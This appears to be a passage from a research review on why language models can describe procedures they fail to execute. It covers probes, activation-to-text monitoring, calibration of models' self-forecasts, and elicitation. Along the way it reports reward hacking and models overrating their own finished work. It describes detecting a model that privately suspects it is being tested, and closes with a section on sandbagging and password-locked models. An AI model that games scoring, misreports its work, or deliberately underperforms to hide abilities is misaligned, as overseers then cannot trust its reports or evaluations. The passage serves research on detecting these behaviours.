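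The results also don't clearly show that the models recognized the corruption but didn't report it. The researchers asked for confidence scores but didn't ask whether an earlier step was wrong. When the probe flagged corruption and the model redid the previous step, the share of cases in which the probe detected corruption fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve. The simplest explanation is that these models are bad at the problems even without the corruption.

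With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the corrupted problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2%. Goel and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning widens the gap. But accuracy on the clean problems also fell by more than half. That is very odd for simple arithmetic, so I would first suspect that answers were truncated or misread.

### When a readable pattern counts as knowledge

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that probes detect correlations and don't identify causes. The words of a prompt leave traces in the activations, so a probe can often recover facts about the prompt that don't affect the model's answer.

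The probe may also make the judgement itself. From labelled examples, it can learn that "chest" and "breathing" usually mean danger, even if the model never combines those words into a judgement. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word an arbitrary label, trained the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtracted the resulting accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. If a probe learns the arbitrary labels almost as well, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model. A simpler check is to train a classifier on the words alone. The clinical probe's 0.96 at the first layer suggests that such a classifier would have done very well.

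Researchers can also test a probe on a kind of case left out of its training. Goel and colleagues trained theirs on four types of planted error and tested it on the fifth. Its AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every held-out type and every model, including for errors that changed a number by only 1. This makes it unlikely that the probe had just learned what each type of error looks like. But all the problems came from twelve templates with numbers drawn from fixed lists, so a wrong value might look unusual even if the model hadn't checked the sum.

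These checks don't show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the output changes as the pattern's meaning predicts. They also need a comparison, such as the pattern Eftekharizadeh built from shuffled labels. Basu and colleagues compared their pattern with a random one. At the same strength, the random pattern corrected 3 missed hazards but lost 9 correct detections, while the real one produced a net gain of 10. The real pattern therefore probably affected the replies. But it represented the difference between caught and missed hazards, which overlapped only partly with the difference between hazardous and safe messages, so this result doesn't show that Qwen's replies draw on the information the probe detected.

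Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. A monitor could use this signal even if the model itself does not, as long as the signal appears reliably when the model cheats. Saying that the model *knows* it is cheating is a stronger claim, which requires evidence that the signal affects the model's behaviour as knowledge would.

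### When the knowledge is a skill

Christiano and colleagues asked about facts about the outside world, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and people understand that question. It is less clear what there is to elicit when the knowledge is a skill, such as adding two numbers.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its activations contained an estimate near 92 and a last digit of 5, but no evidence suggests that they also contained a description of the method. The researchers pieced that description together from many experiments. Even a perfect direct translation of the activations could include "about 92" and "ends in 5" but no explanation of how the two combine.

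A probe for truthfulness might also fail to flag Claude's account of carrying the 1, because the textbook method is correct and the model could represent it as correct.

Training a reporter on human judgement would make this problem worse. In the diamond example, people know the answer in at least some easy cases, but they can't tell by looking which method a model used, such as whether it carried the 1. They are likely to approve the explanation they learned at school, which would then score well on every training example. Guo and colleagues' hint-removal check avoids human judgement, but it can't label the steps of a method.

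Probes can't easily fill the gap, because researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. Suppose they trained a probe to detect whether a sum requires carrying. In $36 + 59$, this depends only on whether $6 + 9$ is at least 10, so a probe could compute it from any activations that clearly represent the two last digits. It would succeed even on a model that never carries. To find out whether a model carries, researchers need interventions like the ones on Claude's last-digit features.

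In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) argues more generally that monitoring based on a model's words, or on internal patterns that researchers define in words, can never be completely reliable. His reason is that a model computes with activations and uses language only at its input and output, where translation loses information. He recommends that developers also isolate models in ways that don't depend on this monitoring, for example by tracking the data a model produces and keeping that data from influencing protected parts of a system. His argument doesn't show how often translation goes wrong, but the possibility is a good reason to want safeguards that would still work if it did.

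### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools produce descriptions without a list of things to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy, $V$, turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other, $R$, tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. In its simplest form, the training minimises the reconstruction error

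$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{a} - R(V(\mathbf{a})) \rVert^2$$

This method produces whole passages rather than the single words listed by the Jacobian lens. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used it to help find cases where the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. They checked these findings with other methods.

A description scores well in training if the second copy can rebuild the activations from it, so even a partly false one might score well. No human rates the descriptions, so training doesn't directly reward the tool for writing what a person would believe. It also doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that any particular sentence is right.

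In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that such tools have become more important to Anthropic because its newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss more.

Lindsey's team has long aimed to explain fully how networks work, but this proved difficult, and it has shifted towards research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team finds translating activations into text more tractable, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor its deployed models. But the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. They are better suited to revealing a belief the model hasn't stated, such as a suspicion that it is being tested,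 than to checking its account of a method whose steps are spread over many layers.

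## Theories of why description and execution come apart

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the gap. More than one may be true, even of the same error, but they imply different ways to narrow the gap.

| Explanation | Why a model describes a task correctly but does it wrongly | What should narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | It has read many descriptions of the procedure but few complete worked cases | Training that pairs descriptions with worked cases |
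| Limited computation | The task needs more consecutive steps than one forward pass allows | Written steps, especially on long tasks |
| Separate storage | What it has learned sits where the computation that produces the answer can't use it | Moving or connecting that knowledge or, on Zhang's view, a new architecture |
| Competition | A habit outweighs the rule | Weakening the habit or removing what triggers it |

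### What training text ties together

Textbooks often state how to multiply long numbers but rarely show every step of a long calculation. Next-token prediction includes no check that a worked answer follows from the rule.

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure just by reading it. They generated short Python functions that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen3-14B first on 100 of these functions with both the code and worked examples, then on another 100 with the code alone. They then asked it for the results of functions from the second group without giving the code in the prompt.

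Let $c$ be a prompt that identifies a function, $s$ its code, $x$ an input and $y$ the worked answer. The two kinds of training minimise

$$\text{description: } -\log p_\theta(s \mid c) \qquad\qquad \text{execution: } -\log p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$$

The code-only training stage includes no inputs or answers. The model solved 37% of the test problems after both stages, but few or none after either stage alone. Reading a procedure is therefore not enough to learn to execute it, as the training-text explanation predicts.

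The result also counts against Zhang's stronger claim that next-token prediction gives instructions no way to guide execution. Once Qwen had seen enough code paired with worked examples, ordinary next-token training on new code taught it new functions. Real training text contains many such pairs, so next-token prediction probably does create a weak link between instructions and execution.

Training on worked examples alone has a different weakness, because the model can learn common cases better than rare ones. When Cook and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of a cipher that mostly used a few alphabet shifts, it did worse on other shifts. Training on the cipher's code made its performance more even across shifts, and combining the code with the examples worked best.

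Recall of facts also depends on how the training text presents them. Zhang cites tests in which GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions about celebrities' parents, such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% when given the parent's name and asked for the child. Zhang blames the architecture and argues that balancing the text would not help, but also cites a study by Allen-Zhu and Li that suggests the text matters a great deal. Their small model, trained on biographies, correctly answered fewer than 10% of questions about people who did not appear in its practice questions, unless they rewrote, reordered or translated the biographies.

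### How many steps fit in one pass

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can take only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before in a single forward pass. Writing out intermediate steps lets it take more. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth that writes $T$ intermediate steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of $T$ AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, provided the transformer's lists of activations grow slowly with the length of the input.

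Take a circuit of four gates with inputs $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, $x_3=1$ and $x_4=0$:

$$\begin{aligned}
g_1 &= x_1 \text{ AND } x_2 = 0\\
g_2 &= g_1 \text{ OR } x_3 = 1\\
g_3 &= \text{NOT } g_2 = 0\\
g_4 &= g_3 \text{ OR } x_4 = 0
\end{aligned}$$

A model that writes out the value of each gate in a circuit, such as "0, 1, 0, 0", computes one gate per forward pass. Each pass only has to look up one or two earlier values and apply one operation, so the network needs no more layers for 4,000 gates than for four. A model that answers immediately, without writing these values, has to compute the whole chain of gates within the layers of a single pass.

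Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. In one, the model had to combine a series of permutations, like following five cups as someone shuffles them. A few layers were enough for this task when the models used written steps, but without them the models needed a very large number of layers or failed altogether. Modular addition, which a network can split into parts and do in parallel, needed few layers even without written steps.

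A brief outline of the steps may not be enough for a model to carry out a task. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that generating intermediate steps adds little to what a transformer can compute when the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and adds more when it is proportional to the length itself. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between 10 steps and 1,000.

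These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also explain little about failures on easy tasks. Comparing 9.9 with 9.11 takes only a few steps, but Claude still chose the wrong number after writing out the relevant digits.

Zhang's own multiplication test fits the limited-computation explanation well. Three models from 2024 and 2025 multiplied numbers without tools, first directly and then by following a correct breakdown into smaller steps.

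| Correct answers | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-digit numbers, direct | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| 5-digit numbers, with the steps supplied | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| 10-digit numbers, direct | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10-digit numbers, with the steps supplied | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang emphasises the last row. Claude and Gemini carried out 95% to 100% of the individual steps correctly but always failed at the final addition. However, the second row shows that written instructions can guide execution very effectively. The final addition is itself a long procedure, so failing at it doesn't show that these models can't follow instructions.

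Zhang also cites Li and colleagues to argue that no single pass can multiply exactly, on the mistaken grounds that multiplication lies outside a class of problems called TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when they also have gates that take a majority vote, and multiplication is one of them. Li and colleagues prove a tighter limit for networks with fixed numerical precision. That limit rules out multiplying numbers of unlimited length, but neither it nor the TC⁰ limit rules out multiplying five-digit numbers.

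### Zhang's three claims

Zhang argues that models, because of how they are built, store instructions separately from the ability to execute them. According to Zhang, models represent numbers badly, their layers can't calculate exactly, and training leaves explanation and execution on different pathways.

Before the first layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Zhang argues that training averages each embedding over all the contexts in which the token appears, so the use of numbers in dates and software versions interferes with arithmetic. LLaMA2-7B-chat continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but continued "9.9 is a" with words such as "number" and "decimal". Its embedding for "10" was also closer to the one for "1" than to the one for "9".

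The second finding is unsurprising because LLaMA2 splits numbers into single digits, so "10" begins with the token "1". For the same reason, "9.11" has no single embedding that training could contaminate. The continuations do show that the model associates 9.11 with a date, but the prompt "9.11 is a" lacks the mathematical context that later layers can use when the question is which number is larger.

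The claim about calculation rests on a proof. A model's feed-forward parts, which transform the activations at each token, compute piecewise linear functions, which consist of flat pieces joined together. On any flat piece, the mixed second derivative is zero, but for multiplication it is

$$\frac{\partial^2 (xy)}{\partial x\,\partial y} = 1$$

A piecewise linear function cannot multiply all real numbers exactly. But a model multiplies digits, and such a function can give the exact product for each of the 100 pairs of digits. Long multiplication needs only those products and addition.

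Zhang also compared the activations at each layer of LLaMA2-7B with those at the last layer, using ten multiplications and ten additions. The similarity rose from about 0.07 in the early layers to 0.48 in the late ones. Zhang concludes that the model assembles memorised patterns instead of running an algorithm. But each layer adds to the output of the one before, so a model running a perfect algorithm could show the same rise.

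To support the claim about separate pathways, Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an instruction, an equation and a sentence containing the result. On a t-SNE plot, which shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours together, LLaMA2's representations of the instructions fell in a different region from those of the equations and sentences. Distances between clusters on such plots can be misleading, as Zhang partly acknowledges, so Zhang also measured distances between the average representations, which do not depend on the plot. These showed the same separation.

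But an instruction such as "To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts" also differs from "56 × 76 = 4256" in length, vocabulary and style, and any of these differences could separate the two groups. Zhang tested only how the model represents finished text, not what happens when it calculates, and did not alter the activations to see whether explanation and execution could fail independently. The model, LLaMA2, also dates from 2023. The experiment that swapped Spanish for French inside Claude is better evidence that a model can name something and do it through partly different representations, although it didn't involve a procedure.

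*The Validation Gap* (2025) describes another partial separation between doing arithmetic and checking it. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a few attention heads seemed to check whether the numbers in a solution matched each other. The model could spot an error that appeared only in the calculation, but tended to miss it when the final answer repeated the same wrong number. Replacing the activations of six heads with their activations from a case where the model could detect the error strongly changed how often it found the error. Separate parts of a model can therefore influence each other, and researchers can sometimes change that influence.

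### Facts in the wrong layer

The best evidence for the storage explanation comes from Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on new facts, for example that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets it. They then asked questions that combined two of these facts, such as which drug targets a protein that embryos express. Qwen-2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the single facts but answered only 12.4% of the combined questions correctly.

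To find out whether the information was present but unused, the researchers copied the activations for the entity in the question, such as "embryo", from one layer of the model to another. They call this *self-patching*. If $h_E^{(\ell)}$ stands for the entity's activations at layer $\ell$, they replaced

$$h_E^{(\text{target})} \leftarrow h_E^{(\text{source})}$$

and let the model continue from there. This adds no new information, since both sets of activations come from the same model and the same question.

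| Qwen-2.5-7B on questions that chain two facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.4% |
| Activations from an unrelated fact | 19.4% |
| Prompt for a chain of thought | 39.0% |
| Self-patching at the best layer | 50.4% |

Moving activations from early or late layers into the middle layers worked best. Since early activations helped, the gap can't be entirely due to the model finding the fact too late to use it. Dai and colleagues conclude that the problem is routing rather than capacity.

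They chose the best layer after seeing the results, so 50.4% is an optimistic figure. A training method they developed offers stronger support because it uses the same pair of layers throughout and requires no patching afterwards. It adds a term to the usual loss that pulls the entity's activations in a middle layer towards those in a later one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y^* \mid P) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert h_E^{\text{middle}} - h_E^{\text{late}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_E^{\text{late}}\rVert^2}$$

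Here $P$ is a question about a single fact, $y^*$ is its answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. Training applies the pull only to the middle layer. The method nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about 20% in two Llama models, without harming recall of the single facts.

The study supports part of Zhang's explanation by showing that a model can store information in places its reasoning doesn't use. But a change in training reduced the problem while the architecture stayed the same. The study also looked at recently learned facts, and a procedure such as long multiplication may not be stored in a few layers that researchers can copy.

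### When a habit beats the rule

According to the competition explanation, the rule and a shortcut both influence the answer, and the shortcut sometimes has the stronger influence. Errors should then be biased in a particular direction and depend on how familiar the case looks. The river comparisons fit this well, because smaller models relied on cues such as fame and word order even when they had both rivers' lengths. The bandit experiment also fits well, because Gemma kept pressing familiar buttons.

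Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found a similar dependence on format in the decimal error. Llama-3.1-8B said 9.11 was bigger than 9.8 every time in a question-and-answer format and 95% of the time in its chat format, but it gave the right answer in a simpler format. The numbers and their embeddings were the same in all three formats, so contaminated embeddings can't be the whole cause.

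Features associated with the question-and-answer format were about 1.5 times as strong when the model failed, and Sandoval argues that they overrode the features for comparing numbers. Copying the attention output at layer 10 from the working format into the failing one corrected the answer, and copying it in the other direction produced the error.

The evidence is narrow. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times but always had the model pick its most probable token, so the repetitions add little. Only two of five pairs of numbers, both with a number ending in ".11", produced the error in the question-and-answer format, and the repair worked for one of them. The model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, which it would have got wrong if it were simply comparing 7 with 12. Sandoval also reports that only even-numbered attention heads could make the repair, but heads are numbered arbitrarily, so that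 result needs replication.

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied a larger set of errors. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B was calculating a determinant, a number found from a square grid of numbers by adding and subtracting products in a fixed pattern of signs. It calculated every product correctly but wrote one minus where it needed a plus, and answered 323 instead of 83.

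The researchers traced the sign to the last quarter of the network. In Qwen, two late layers pushed towards a minus whichever sign was correct, and a layer between them countered them when the model wrote a plus. Errors occurred when this counteracting effect was too weak. Across five models and two tasks, wrong minuses outnumbered wrong pluses by 1,037 to 491, as one would expect if the models were biased towards minus.

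In Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, the late layers strengthened whichever sign the model was about to write, so they showed no conflict between a habit and a rule. When the researchers subtracted the pattern for the written sign from the activations, they corrected 13 of 14 wrong minuses in one of Llama's tasks but almost none of the errors in Phi-4, where many layers contributed to the sign. They did not ask the models to state the rule for signs, so the study shows how a habit can spoil an otherwise correct calculation but doesn't measure the gap between describing the rule and following it.

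### Is the gap permanent?

Zhang predicts that the gap will persist in models of every family and size unless developers change the architecture, and regards reasoning and tools as workarounds. That description fits tools, since a calculator does the work without changing the network, but it fits reasoning less well because the model still carries out each step itself.

Reasoning helps most on tasks such as long running sums, as the limited-computation explanation predicts. It also helps models compare the lengths of two rivers. A shortage of steps seems a less likely cause of errors there, although recalling both lengths and then comparing them takes more than one step. Writing down the lengths could help by making them harder for a shortcut to override. But reasoning barely improved counting in a row of identical letters, and in the study by Dai and colleagues it reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy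 from 77.4% to 39.8% on questions about what two entities have in common.

The evidence on model size is mixed. The gap between using grammar and judging it narrowed in larger models. In the study by Cook and colleagues, larger models also learned more from code. But a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached only 12.4% accuracy on chained facts, compared with 7.8% for one with 1.5 billion. Larger models usually have more layers and often more training, so their gains don't favour one explanation over another.

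The effects of reinforcement learning are harder for Zhang to explain. Cook and colleagues trained models on the code of every function, then had them practise only some of the functions. The models' ability carried over to the unpractised functions faster with reinforcement learning than with training on worked solutions. In the bandit experiment, reinforcement learning also made small models explore more, although nobody measured the gap in those models. Reinforcement learning changes a network's weights but not its architecture, so any gap it narrows can't be due entirely to the architecture.

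A network of fixed depth can take only so many dependent steps in one pass, and this limit looks permanent. It constrains execution whether or not the model can describe the task, though writing out the steps relaxes it. Zhang's analysis covers only models without tools or explicit reasoning, which leaves out the way people now use the strongest models. Several kinds of training have shrunk the rest of the gap, but it may not disappear, since even the newer models in the grid-puzzle tests wrote correct programs and then misapplied the same rules.

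### Split-brain patients and apraxia

Zhang calls the gap "computational split-brain syndrome", after patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. *A consequence of failed sequential learning* (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Roger Sperry, who wrote that each half seems to have "its own, largely separate, cognitive domain" and its own memories. The left half can understand printed and spoken words, while the right half understands spatial information and images.

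The comparison shows how one part of a system might give an explanation without access to what another part did, but nobody has found a cut connection like this in a language model. The model's layers handle both explanations and calculations, and attention lets it use instructions it has already read or written. For example, Claude followed the steps it was given for multiplying five-digit numbers.

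Zhang also mentions patients who can describe actions they can't perform. This resembles apraxia, in which brain damage impairs learned movements although the muscles still work. Some patients can't wave goodbye on request but do so naturally when someone leaves. Llama's decimal error is similar in that the ability appears in one setting but not another. But apraxia usually damages a skill the person once had, whereas a model may never have learned to execute the procedure it describes. A patient also describes an action in speech and performs it with the body, while a model does both by predicting text.

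As with double dissociations, a specific failure doesn't imply that the lost ability has its own separate part. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' failures with aphasia and concludes that models generate language through a densely entangled network that can still be disrupted in highly specific ways. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison, in which researchers start from a component they know a model lacks and predict how the model's errors should differ from the patients' errors. Researchers have not identified such a component for the gap between description and execution.

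## Asking models what they can do: self-forecasts as capability tests

Asking a model which tasks it can do would take much less work than testing it on every task someone might give it. An agent that could answer accurately could also use its answers to decide when to ask for help. These forecasts describe work the model hasn't done yet, so researchers can check them by having the model attempt the work.

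### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities of success match its actual success rates. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 tasks a 70% chance, it completes about 70 of them. *Discrimination* is a model's ability to give higher probabilities to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail. The AUROC, introduced earlier for probes, measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

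A model can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose it forecasts its success on 300 tasks, with these invented results:

| Tasks | Forecast for each task | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 95% | 70% |
| 100 medium | 85% | 40% |
| 100 hard | 75% | 10% |

The model puts the three groups in the right order, and its AUROC is 0.78. But it overstates its chances in every group. On average it forecasts a success rate of 85% and achieves 40%, so its *overconfidence* is 45 percentage points.

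The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. If $p_i$ is the forecast for task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score over $N$ tasks is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. This model's 0.41 is worse than the 0.24 it would get by forecasting 40% for every task. Someone with a record of its results could replace its forecasts of 95%, 85% and 75% with 70%, 40% and 10%. That would improve the score to 0.18 but leave the AUROC at 0.78, because the order of the tasks stays the same. It is therefore fairly easy to correct overconfidence from outside the model, but not poor discrimination between tasks.

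### Forecasts on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested self-forecasts in three settings. In the first, they asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would pass. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling which tasks they would pass. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

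The researchers switched off reasoning for this test so that a model couldn't solve the task in its chain of thought before giving its forecast.

In the second setting, a model received nine job offers in a row, each for a Python task, and could accept or decline each one. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. After each job it took, the model learned the result.

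Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half the jobs by the fifth offer. Its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which jobs it would succeed at. Declining jobs at random would have earned nothing, so Sonnet must have been able to rank the tasks from the start but profited from this only once it became more selective. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned almost nothing. Even after repeated failures, every model still forecast a success rate above 50%.

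The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts of their own performance, allowing for some risk aversion. Their main problem was therefore that these forecasts were inaccurate. Gemma had the opposite problem in the bandit experiment, where it often identified the right button but pressed a different one.

The third setting used 499 multi-step software repair tasks. Ten models could make up to 70 tool calls per task and gave a new forecast after each call. Most models' forecasts didn't improve as the models learned more about the task, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they would complete than on tasks they would fail, so their discrimination improved at first. It then fell below its starting point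 as their confidence in the failing attempts caught up. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

### Coding agents and terminal agents

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 100 harder software tasks with three newer models. Each forecast came from a separate copy of the same model, which could read the code but not run it.

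| Model | Actual success | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Forecast three-quarters through | Forecast for the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The widest gap in the last column, 77% against 22%, comes from Gemini's judgments of finished work, which are closer to reviews than forecasts. Gemini's forecasts before work began averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, and their AUROC was 0.53.

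Confidence fell during the work by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, so the drop did little to indicate whether an attempt would succeed. This differs from what Barkan and colleagues saw in Claude Sonnet. The tasks and models were different, and the forecaster here was an observer told to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its forecasts for finished work. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for bad work than for good work, although the samples were too small to rule out chance. GPT lowered its forecasts for good and bad work by about the same amount. Simply rescaling GPT's original forecasts calibrated them much better than telling it to look for bugs did. But if a model can hardly tell its successes from its failures, rescaling mostly moves every forecast towards the model's average success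 rate. The forecasts are then well calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which work to check.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared one leading open model, GLM-5.2, with two small models on tasks in a computer terminal. Each model forecast its success from the task description alone. The next table covers the easier of two task sets. Its average forecasts are calculated by adding each model's published overconfidence to its success rate.

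| Model | Success on one attempt | Overconfidence in points | Average forecast | Tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 | 86% | 92% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 | 80% | 85% |

Qwen succeeded far less often than GLM but forecast nearly as high a success rate. On one task from the harder set, both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. Across the harder set, all three models lowered their forecasts by less than their success rates fell, so their overconfidence rose to 15, 24 and 41 points. GLM was the only leading model in the study, so the comparison doesn't show that leading models in general are better calibrated.

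The same bias appears when models choose whether to do a task. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) let models solve each problem or delegate it, and every model kept more problems than it could solve. The bias also persists in newer models after they finish a task. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their programs by 20 points on average.

### Self-knowledge or a guess about difficulty

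A model can predict its own success better than chance without self-knowledge, because some tasks are hard for nearly every model. To separate self-knowledge from general knowledge of task difficulty, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with an outsider's. When models read a record of their own past behaviour, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.19. The outsider, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records. Models also predicted their behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's, so having produced the record gave them no advantage.

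An even simpler outside measure sometimes predicts failure better than asking the model does. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested small agents on simulated household tasks. Among repeated attempts at the same task, the number of steps taken so far predicted the outcome better than the agent's stated confidence did. For one agent, the AUROCs were 0.75 for step count and 0.65 for stated confidence. An attempt that has already taken many steps is probably going badly, even if the agent says it is confident.

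The accuracy of a model's forecast also depends on how the question is worded. Across 12 models and 38 tasks, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' reports of their own ability and of the effort a task required predicted success better than their reports of confidence did. A forecast may therefore be inaccurate partly because of the question the model was asked.

### Telling a model its weaknesses

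A model could also have accurate information about its weaknesses and ignore it. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested this in 16 models. He first measured each model's accuracy in eight subject areas and classed those below its median as weak. The models then worked on tasks with two parts that drew on different areas. For each part, a model could answer alone or hand the question over, for example to a tool. The main measure is the *confident failure rate*:

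$$\text{CFR} = \frac{\text{weak-area parts that the model answered alone and got wrong}}{\text{all weak-area parts}}$$

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its scores | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
| The model sees its scores and instructions on how to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program uses the scores to decide what to hand over | 14.3% |

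In his discussion, Wang writes that models failed to act on their self-knowledge in 56.2% of weak-area cases. This is the figure for the first row, and it is slightly lower than the average in his results. Both figures are weak evidence that the models had this self-knowledge. Wang identified the weak areas from test scores, and his main measure of self-knowledge compares a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers with its accuracy when it doesn't. Those two accuracies can differ even if the model cannot identify its weak areas.

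The second row is better evidence of a knowing-doing gap because the models' scores were in the prompt, yet including them made no detectable difference to the failure rate. Clear instructions helped a little, so part of the problem may have been that the prompt didn't make clear how to use the scores.

Routing from outside worked best, but the fall to 14.3% exaggerates the benefit, because a part that the program hands over can't count as a confident failure even if the helper gets it wrong. When Wang used a helper that was right only about half the time, overall success still rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, even though the model would have correctly answered about 39% of the questions handed over. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading proprietary model in the study, so newer models may make better use of their scores.

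### When a model can do more than it shows

Overconfidence is a problem for someone who wants to rely on a model, but underestimating a model's abilities is worse when the goal is to find out whether it is dangerous. A model capable of a task may still fail a test of it because the prompt was unclear, it lacked a calculator, or its developer trained it to refuse. It may also *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than it can.

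*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Let $a_e$ be its success rate under one method of elicitation $e$, such as a particular prompt with particular tools. Its best possible performance is

$$a^* = \max_e a_e \;\ge\; a_e$$

so a test with one method only gives a lower bound. The last column of the terminal-task table shows how loose that bound can be. Qwen solved 42% of the tasks on a single attempt but 85% of them at least once in 32 attempts. Whether the extra successes are any use depends on who can recognise them. On one task, Qwen succeeded once in 32 attempts and rated 31 of the attempts as successful. A user who relied on Qwen's judgement would gain little, while a user with an automatic check would simply keep the one that worked.

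Better prompts and tools can reveal ability that a model doesn't use by default, but a model that is hiding an ability may perform poorly on any prompt the evaluator thinks of. Evaluators therefore also use *fine-tuning*, a short round of further training on correct examples. A handful of examples rarely teaches a difficult skill from scratch, so if they produce a large improvement, the model probably had most of the skill already.

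Researchers test these methods on models in which they have deliberately hidden an ability. A *password-locked* model imitates a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) summarizes two earlier studies of such models. In one, fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. In the other, prompting was enough for multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered coding ability in a model to which researchers had also applied *circuit-breaking*, a method that disrupts the relevant activations.

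Evaluators can also alter activations directly. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a small edit to a model's activations recovered as much ability from password-locked models as fine-tuning did. An earlier comparison had found that this kind of method failed. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) recovered hidden ability by intervening on selected attention heads, which had little effect on scores when the models weren't sandbagging.

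All of these researchers knew what they were looking for. A model that hid an ability on its own might do so in a way that resists the same methods, and an evaluator who found nothing could not tell whether the ability was hidden or absent. Fine-tuning can also produce a false positive by teaching the skill it was supposed to reveal. One way to check is to take a model known to lack the skill, fine-tune it on the same examples, and see whether it improves as much.

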